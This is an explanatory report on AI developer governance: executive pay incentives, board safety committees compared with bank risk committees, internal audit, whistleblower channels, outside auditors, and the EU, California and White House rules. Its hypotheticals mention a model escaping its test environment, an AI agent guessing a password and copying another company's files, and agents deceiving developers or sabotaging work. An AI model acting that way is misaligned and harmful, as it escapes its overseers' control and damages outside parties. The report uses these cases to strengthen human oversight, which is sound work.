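OpenAI's return is also a poor guide to what its executives earn. It lists Sam Altman as receiving $65,638 in pay and $48,036 in other compensation, less in total than D'Angelo received for five hours a week. Greg Brockman received $240,176. Fortune (2024) noted that the previous year's return left out any equity-based pay that OpenAI's officers might have received. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, says in WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) that such forms are not well suited to showing OpenAI's activities. The 2024 return listed the nonprofit's total assets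 as $14.7 million, less than a year before OpenAI valued the nonprofit's stake at $130 billion.

The form also includes questions about how an organisation sets pay. OpenAI answered that independent people had approved its chief executive's pay using data from comparable organisations, but answered no to the same question about other officers and key employees. The second answer may be less concerning because the nonprofit itself paid only one officer, who received $12,933.

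### Altman and Musk

Altman had no direct equity in OpenAI, as last reported. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Received $76,001 in Pay Last Year, Filing Shows* (2024) quotes him as saying he receives "whatever the minimum for health insurance is." By then, the company had discussed giving him a stake.

An executive without shares loses nothing directly when a delay lowers the company's value, so in this respect Altman has less reason than Amodei to hurry a release. His direct loss would also be smaller if an accident ruined the company. His outside investments may give him other reasons to want OpenAI to spend and grow quickly, and he could still receive a stake later. If OpenAI lists its shares, it will have to disclose any equity it has given him.

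Musk received $54,080 as SpaceX's chief executive in 2025. SpaceX went public in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. If he still held about 42% of the equity, a 1% change in that valuation would have changed the value of his stake by roughly $7.4 billion, more than 100,000 times his salary.

SpaceX has also promised Musk restricted shares with extra votes if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts a million people on Mars. The market-value target resembles those in the Tesla pay plan at issue in *Tornetta v. Musk*. Musk would get nothing from the award if SpaceX narrowly missed the targets, and the award would take nothing from him if the company collapsed, so by itself it rewards large gambles. His existing shares discourage such gambles, because he would lose more than anybody else if one failed. But neither the award nor the shares would penalize him for harm to people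 outside the company.

### Does any AI developer tie pay to safety?

Microsoft is the clearest example of a company that comes close to tying executive pay to safety. In 2024, after hackers linked to China broke into American officials' email accounts through its systems, the company decided to base a third of the individual part of its top executives' bonuses on cybersecurity. This covers the security of Microsoft's products and systems, which is only one of the issues a safety committee has to consider. The Amodeis' RSUs reportedly depend on continued employment and the listing, and Musk's award reportedly depends on goals for market value and Mars. OpenAI does not publish the terms of its executives' bonuses.

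Companies in other industries have much more experience with such bonuses, with mixed results. In April 2010, an explosion on Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by Transocean, killed eleven workers, nine of them Transocean employees. The following year, Transocean told its shareholders that 2010 had been its best year ever for safety, and paid executives part of their bonuses on that basis. Its bonus formula used the company-wide rate of incidents and their potential severity, so the company could score well despite a catastrophe. After public criticism, the executives donated the safety part of their bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

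An AI developer could make the same mistake by paying bonuses for a low number of reported incidents. In the hypothetical case of the model that escaped in three of 200 test runs, such a bonus would give staff a reason to classify the escapes as test faults.

Vague targets avoid this problem but create another. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita's *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022) examined chief executives' pay at the very large American companies in the S&P 100. About half of the companies used environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals in setting that pay, a category that includes workplace safety. In almost all of these cases, outsiders could not tell whether the goals had given the chief executive a real incentive or had just added to his pay. A board that wants to please its chief executive can easily decide that he has met a goal such as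 "strengthening the safety culture".

Some evidence is more encouraging. In *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* (2023), Shira Cohen, Igor Kadach and colleagues studied listed companies in 21 countries. The proportion that tied executive pay to environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals rose from 1% in 2011 to 38% in 2021. Companies that did this later did better on important ESG measures, though not financially. The comparison can't establish that the bonuses caused the improvement, because a company may adopt them after deciding to take ESG more seriously.

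Boeing made a larger change in 2024, after the panel came off one of its aircraft. It based 60% of the annual bonus for staff in its commercial aircraft division on safety and quality. A bonus like this may work for people whose income comes mainly from pay, but it would have little effect on Anthropic's founders. Even if Dario Amodei's entire 2025 pay had depended on safety, a 0.09% rise in the share price would have made up for losing it.

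Companies can also take pay back. Anthropic's clawback policy lets it recover pay from executives if it has to correct its published accounts. As reported, the policy would not apply to an executive who hid a dangerous test result unless the accounts were also wrong.

### What the disclosures leave out

The detailed pay disclosure rules cover only a few people. Anthropic reported individual pay for three executives in 2025, which leaves out most of the people who prepare a model for release. Investors can't see whether the head of safety receives a bonus for meeting launch dates, although the board can ask. Companies may also withhold specific bonus targets if publishing them would help competitors.

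Loans can make an executive more sensitive to the share price without changing how many shares he owns. An executive who has borrowed against his shares may have to sell them if the price falls far enough, so even a temporary drop after a delayed release could be expensive. American law has banned most personal loans from listed companies to their executives since 2002, and listed companies must disclose shares that executives have pledged as security. Anthropic forbids its executives to pledge shares or to hedge against a fall in their value. Private companies have more freedom. SpaceX lent Musk $1 billion in October 2022, around the time he bought Twitter, and he repaid it the following month. The public learned about the loan from The Wall Street Journal almost a year later.

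Share sales are easier to follow once a company lists, but the rules on reporting trades apply only to directors, senior officers and holders of more than 10% of a class of shares. The Amodeis clearly have to report. The other five founders each own about 1.3% of Anthropic, so their obligations depend on their positions and on whether the law treats the founders as a group. Because the rules also cover gifts of shares, they will help outsiders check whether the Amodeis keep their pledge.

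An executive who gives shares to a charity may still control what happens to them. JawaPos' *Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun* (2026) reports that the Musk Foundation had assets of about $16 billion and gave away almost $400 million in 2025, more than $310 million of it to another nonprofit that Musk founded, which runs a school in Texas. The foundation's three directors are Musk, the head of his family office and one other person. The foundation also put $20 million into a donor-advised fund, an account at a larger charity from which the donor can recommend grants later. Those grants don't have to appear under the donor's name.

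Some of the foundation's other gifts went to Memphis, where xAI has its Colossus data centre. They included $9.4 million to a hospital foundation and $5.9 million to a group that evaluates anti-poverty programmes. The gifts may simply be charity, but they could also help xAI win local support. SpaceX's pay and ownership tables would not include them, because the money came from Musk's foundation rather than the company.

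## Which committee designs make oversight more reliable?

Safety committees at AI developers are too few and too new for anyone to compare their results, so the best substitute is evidence from banks. Large American banks must have a board risk committee, and researchers have measured whether banks with stronger risk controls had smaller losses.

### Bank risk committees

The Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023) apply to companies that own banks and have at least $100 billion in assets. The risk committee must have a written charter, deal only with risk, meet at least quarterly and keep full records of its decisions. At least one member must have experience managing risk at large, complex financial firms. The chair must count as independent under stock exchange rules. The chair also cannot have worked for the company in the past three years or be a close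 relative of anyone who was an executive officer in that time.

The company must also appoint a chief risk officer, who reports directly to both the committee and the chief executive. This officer must tell the committee about control failures and new risks. The officer's pay must be consistent with an objective assessment of the company's risks.

AI developers don't have to follow this rule. OpenAI's SSC would meet parts of it, since its chair is an outsider with relevant expertise. But the rule would also have OpenAI's head of safety report directly to the SSC, which is stronger than the regular meetings OpenAI promised in 2024.

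Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied similar arrangements from before the rule existed. Their sample was 72 listed bank companies, which held 78% of American banking assets at the end of 2007. They scored each company's risk controls for every year from 1994 to 2009, using six facts:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
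- whether he or she was among the five best-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the risk committee had experience in banking or finance
- whether the committee met more often than the average for all the banks

Each bank's average share-price fall on the worst 5% of trading days in a year was 4.7% across the sample. When a bank's score rose by one standard deviation, this loss was 13.2% smaller the following year, or about 4.1% instead of 4.7%. Comparing different banks gave a smaller difference of 5.4%. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 crisis also had fewer bad loans and better share returns during it.

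A cautious bank might both take fewer risks and appoint a powerful risk officer, in which case the officer would contribute little to the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that this could not explain all of their results, but they admit that the two explanations are very hard to separate. Four of the six facts concern the risk officer, so the study supports giving that officer high standing more than it supports any particular kind of committee. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, up from 40% in 1994, so having one no longer distinguished a well-controlled bank.

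Two of their other findings give reason to doubt that AI developers will improve by themselves. Banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 did not strengthen their controls afterwards any more than other banks did. And banks with strong controls had higher share returns only in the crisis years, so investors gave them little reward in normal times.

A committee that meets often can still fail. The risk committee of Silicon Valley Bank met 18 times in 2022, but the bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of that year, and it collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review found that managers had not given the directors adequate information about risks and that the directors had not held the managers accountable.

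### Who appoints and removes the members?

Directors have good reason to please whoever can remove them, which at a founder-controlled company means the founder. In *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (2017), Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani proposed that public investors (shareholders other than the controller) should help choose some of the independent directors. These directors would mainly review decisions in which the controller's interests conflict with those of public investors, so the controller could still run the business.

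Investors could elect these directors or veto their appointment and removal. Some countries already have rules of this kind. Italian listed companies must reserve at least one board seat for a candidate put forward by minority shareholders. In Israel, appointing certain outside directors generally requires a majority of the voting shares not held by the controlling shareholder.

At Meta, shareholders other than Mark Zuckerberg had about 39% of the votes in 2025, too few to stop him from appointing or removing a director on an oversight committee. If a majority of those shareholders' votes had been enough to veto such a decision, holders of slightly more than 19.5% of all votes could have blocked it.

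Investors have a strong reason to block a contract that enriches the founder at their expense, but they may be the wrong people to choose a safety committee, because a delayed release would also cost them money. Bebchuk and Hamdani's proposal therefore suits committees that review executive pay and related-party transactions better than those that review safety.

A veto over a safety committee's membership would have to go to somebody without shares. Anthropic's trust could approve the members of the safety and risk committee as well as electing most of the board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could be given a veto over changes to the membership of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The drawback is that executives couldn't easily remove a member who turned out to be incompetent or reckless. Fixed terms, with early dismissal only for misconduct, would limit the damage.

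### Expertise

A committee with no technical members has to take the executives' word for what a test result means. The Federal Reserve requires only one expert on a bank's risk committee, but many banks would once have failed to meet that requirement. Ellul and Yerramilli counted each bank once a year and found that in 69% of cases, no independent director on the risk committee had experience in finance.

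Directors with financial expertise are not always cautious. In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014), Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 crisis and did worse during it. The experts may have understood that shareholders stood to gain from those risks. Ellul and Yerramilli also found weaker risk controls at banks whose directors had more financial experience, perhaps because boards relied on their own knowledge instead of controls.

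An AI developer's oversight committee needs at least one member who can read a safety test and notice what is missing. But many of the people who understand advanced models work for a developer, used to work for one or would like to. A strict rule against such ties would exclude most experts, so a committee may need both experts with some past ties and outsiders with none.

### Time and staff

Directors who sit on too many boards monitor less well. *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (Fich and Shivdasani, 2006) found that companies were less profitable, and less likely to dismiss the chief executive after poor results, when most of their outside directors sat on three or more boards. *Busy Directors and Firm Performance* (Hauser, 2018) provides better evidence of causation. Hauser studied mergers that eliminated an entire board, leaving its members with one fewer seat. The other companies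 on whose boards they sat then became more profitable.

AI developers also work faster than an ordinary board's meeting schedule allows for. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. A committee that met quarterly might meet only once between two releases. It could also easily have missed the decisions by OpenAI's staff to continue the company's cyber tests in the summer of 2026.

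A safety committee needs members who can meet at short notice, which would exclude many sitting chief executives. The developer would also have to pay members for more hours, and a larger fee could make them more anxious to keep their seats.

A committee's own staff can do some of the work that part-time directors can't. O'Keefe, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Banking Regulation 2025*, note that the Federal Reserve expects the boards of large banks to manage their own information needs rather than wait for whatever executives send. A safety committee with its own staff of three engineers and a lawyer could have them read the full test logs and prepare questions before a vote.

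The argument for giving committees their own staff rests more on logic than on data. The cost would be small for a large developer. Four people at $1 million each a year would cost less than half of the $8.4 million that Anthropic paid its trust in nine months of 2026. Executives have a more serious objection, which is that every extra person with access to a dangerous model could leak it. Another risk is that the committee's staff would hope for better jobs in the company's main research teams.

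### A risk officer and an internal auditor

A chief risk officer and a head of internal audit do different jobs. If a model escaped from its test environment in 3 of 200 runs, the risk officer would tell the committee about the escapes. The head of internal audit would check whether the staff had counted every escape, whether 200 runs were enough and whether the company had followed its own safety rules.

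Internal audit is a team inside the company that evaluates its risk management and reports to the board instead of the executives. Schuett (2023) argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI developers should copy this standard practice from other industries. At the time, none of the leading developers appeared to have such a team.

Schuett pointed out that the people who test a model during training are often the people who build it, so they may play down worrying results. Employees also have a strong incentive to conclude that safeguards are good enough, because developers have promised to pause work if they are inadequate, and a pause would be extremely expensive. Internal auditors could attend the meetings where employees reach that conclusion, interview staff and read the documents.

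Studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but well-run companies may simply be more likely to invest in it. Schuett does not claim that internal audit would have prevented the crisis at OpenAI in 2023.

Gomez and colleagues worked out what such a team might do. They divide its work into three levels:

| Level | What auditors check | Main advantage | Main weakness |
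|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities and the reliability of safeguards | Examines the source of the danger | Expensive, and results soon go out of date |
| System | Security, monitoring and response to incidents | Tests whether controls work in practice | Cannot tell how dangerous the model is |
| Governance | Who makes decisions, and what they know | Cheap, and results last longer | May miss technical failures |

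The credit-reporting company Equifax has been cited as a warning against relying on governance audits alone. It had risk registers and incident-handling policies, but it failed to fix a known software weakness that hackers exploited in 2017.

Other industries usually audit high-risk areas once a year. An AI developer with a major release every 110 days would release about three models between annual audits. Gomez and colleagues suggest adding rapid reviews, which take six to eight weeks and provide less assurance than a full audit. They favour having an employee lead internal audit and bring in outside specialists. The employee would know the company and could see its most sensitive material, while the specialists would supply missing skills and make the results more credible.

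Executives may complain that auditors delay releases and distract safety staff. Schuett acknowledges a more troubling problem, which is that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors. Few people know both auditing and AI, so an audit team might also depend on the researchers it is supposed to check.

The heads of audit and risk are easier to influence if the chief executive can dismiss them. The Federal Reserve's rule doesn't require the risk committee to approve the dismissal of the head of risk, but European Union banking law requires prior approval from the directors who supervise management. If an equivalent rule applied at OpenAI, the company would need approval from its Safety and Security Committee to dismiss its head of safety.

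The British bank HBOS shows why a committee veto over dismissals might matter. Paul Moore, its head of regulatory risk, lost his job in the mid-2000s. He later told Parliament that the chief executive had dismissed him for warning that the bank was growing too fast. The chief executive attributed Moore's departure to a reorganisation. HBOS nearly collapsed in 2008. A committee with a veto would have had to find out which explanation was right before Moore left.

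### Protected channels for employees

Employees can also report to a committee directly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires audit committees of listed companies to have a procedure for employees to complain anonymously about accounting. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, similarly requires the largest developers to let employees who work on catastrophic risks report dangers anonymously, and to send those who do monthly updates on any investigation. The company must share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except with anyone a report accuses of wrongdoing.

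Some evidence suggests that companies benefit from internal whistleblowing hotlines. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied hotline reports at more than a thousand listed American companies. Companies with more reports later paid less in government fines and faced fewer major lawsuits. A high number of reports may therefore be a sign that employees trust the system, although the study can't prove that the hotlines prevented the lawsuits.

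Employees have good reason to fear retaliation for reporting misconduct. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined frauds at large American companies. In 82% of cases with a named employee whistleblower, the whistleblower claimed to have lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. An anonymous channel helps less in a small safety team, where a manager may be able to guess who wrote a report from its contents.

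SB 53's quarterly deadline for passing employees' reports to directors is also too slow for an emergency, and the law doesn't require reports to go to directors before officers. A developer could fix both problems by sending each report to the chair of its safety committee as soon as it arrives. The committee would have to sort serious warnings from personal grievances and mistakes, which is another reason to give it staff. It would also need the power to investigate the dismissal of anyone who had made a report.

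### Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

An auditor whom executives choose and pay has a reason not to upset them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

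The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of who chooses the auditor. A committee of directors is also less independent of the company than a researcher who assigns auditors at random. Still, the result supports taking the choice away from the executives whose work the auditor will examine. Audit committees already choose the accountants who check a listed company's books.

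Safety audits are harder because they may require access to dangerous material. Gomez and colleagues describe METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. METR relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions instead of inspecting the sensitive evidence. This protected Anthropic's secrets, but METR had to trust some of those answers.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed several levels of assurance. The lowest would come from a time-limited audit, and the highest would require continuous checks that could detect deception by the company. A committee could use such a scale to judge how much to rely on an auditor's approval.

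In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for developers to accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could notice a problem before executives had written a briefing about it.

It is unclear whether these evaluators will report to a board committee, to executives or to the public. If their findings went first to the head of research, they could reach the board late or in a milder form. If the evaluators reported to the safety committee and management at the same time, no executive could keep their findings from the committee. Executives should also need the committee's approval to end an evaluator's contract, since evaluators who depend on executives for access may become reluctant to criticise them.

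### Publishing minutes or decisions

Publishing what a committee does would let outsiders judge whether it ever opposes the executives, but it might also change what members are willing to say. Some evidence comes from the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, whose members learned in 1993 that the public would eventually be able to read transcripts of their meetings. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) that members then expressed disagreement less often. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat found in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018) that members conformed more but also prepared better, and judged that the preparation mattered more.

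A safety committee could avoid much of the conflict by publishing its decisions, including any that executives opposed, and keeping its discussions private. It would still need detailed private minutes so that regulators or a court could later establish what members knew. Companies may worry that news of a delay would move the share price, but listed companies already have to handle other bad news of that kind.

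### What laws, codes and the White House accord require

Governments have started to ask for parts of these designs. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it.

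| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary, but linked to the AI Act | Law, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | Voluntary |
| Role of the board | Oversees serious risks, through a committee or equivalent body | Receives employees' reports at least quarterly | An independent committee oversees controls and receives audit reports |
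| Internal checks | Someone must assess risk management and report to the board | Company must publish how it governs its safety processes | A team checks that controls work |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluators, with some exceptions | Company must disclose how it uses outside assessors | An outside auditor or evaluator |
| Reporting incidents to government | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Not among the four commitments |

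The EU Code gives the most detailed description of how a company should divide responsibility for risk. It also asks that the people who manage risk have adequate staff, money and computing power. But Gomez and colleagues point out that each company can decide who assesses its risk management, so an executive could still choose a friendly assessor.

SB 53 helps employees the most and board committees the least, since it doesn't require a developer to have a safety committee. Its definition of a critical incident is also narrow. An AI agent's break-in to another company's computers would not automatically count if nobody was injured, although it might if the agent had deceived its developer in a way that increased the risk of a catastrophe.

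The White House accord comes closest to requiring the kind of committee that banks have. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories agreed that an independent board committee would "oversee and receive reports from the teams operating the controls" and from auditors. The committee must also make sure the company fixes any problems they find.

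These commitments leave important choices to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The four commitments don't define an independent director or give the committee a veto over releases. SpaceX has no known safety committee, so even a basic one would be a change, but Elon Musk would still control who sat on it.

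Regulators can also loosen such rules. The OCC, which supervises national banks, has proposed raising the size threshold for its own stricter risk management standards, so that they would apply to fewer banks. A developer's promise to a government may last longer if the company also writes it into its charter.

### How news of an incident could reach the committee

Suppose an AI agent in an internal training run guesses a password and copies files from another company's server. The developer's monitoring software alerts the engineer on duty. The news then has to pass through the engineer's manager, the head of safety and the chief executive before it reaches the safety committee.

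| Stage | How someone could delay or soften the news | Design that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer reads the alert | A manager has told staff to record such events as test faults | Internal audit automatically receives a copy of every serious alert |
| The manager investigates | The manager waits until the cause is clear | Staff must report within 24 hours, even with incomplete facts |
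| The head of safety writes a report | An executive changes "broke into a server" to "made unexpected contact" | The risk officer sends the original report directly to the committee |
| The chief executive decides when to tell the board | He waits for the next scheduled meeting | The committee's chair can call a meeting within 48 hours |
| Executives brief the committee | They present only one option, a quick repair and a restart | The committee's staff and an outside evaluator read the logs and interview engineers alone |
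| The company restarts training | An executive describes it as a new run that the committee's decision doesn't cover | The committee writes down what must stop and who can restart it, and auditors check |
| The company deals with the aftermath | The chief executive dismisses the risk officer or ends the evaluator's contract | Either step requires the committee's approval |

If the engineer takes one day to report the break-in, the manager three and the head of safety four, and the chief executive then waits five weeks for a meeting, the committee will hear about it after 43 days. The 24-hour deadline and the right to call an urgent meeting would reduce this to about three days. The chief executive could still argue for a restart, but the committee would hear the argument in time to affect the decision.

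A second route also makes it more likely that the committee hears the full story at all. Suppose each of the four people on the ordinary route passes on the full facts 80% of the time. The chance that the facts reach the committee is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

Now suppose the head of internal audit receives the same alert automatically and also passes it on 80% of the time. The chance that at least one route works is:

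1 − (0.59 × 0.20) ≈ 0.88

This calculation assumes that a failure on one route doesn't make a failure on the other more likely. The second route would be much less useful if the chief executive could influence both the head of safety and the head of audit. Both routes also depend on the original alert, and OpenAI was not running all of its monitors during the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.
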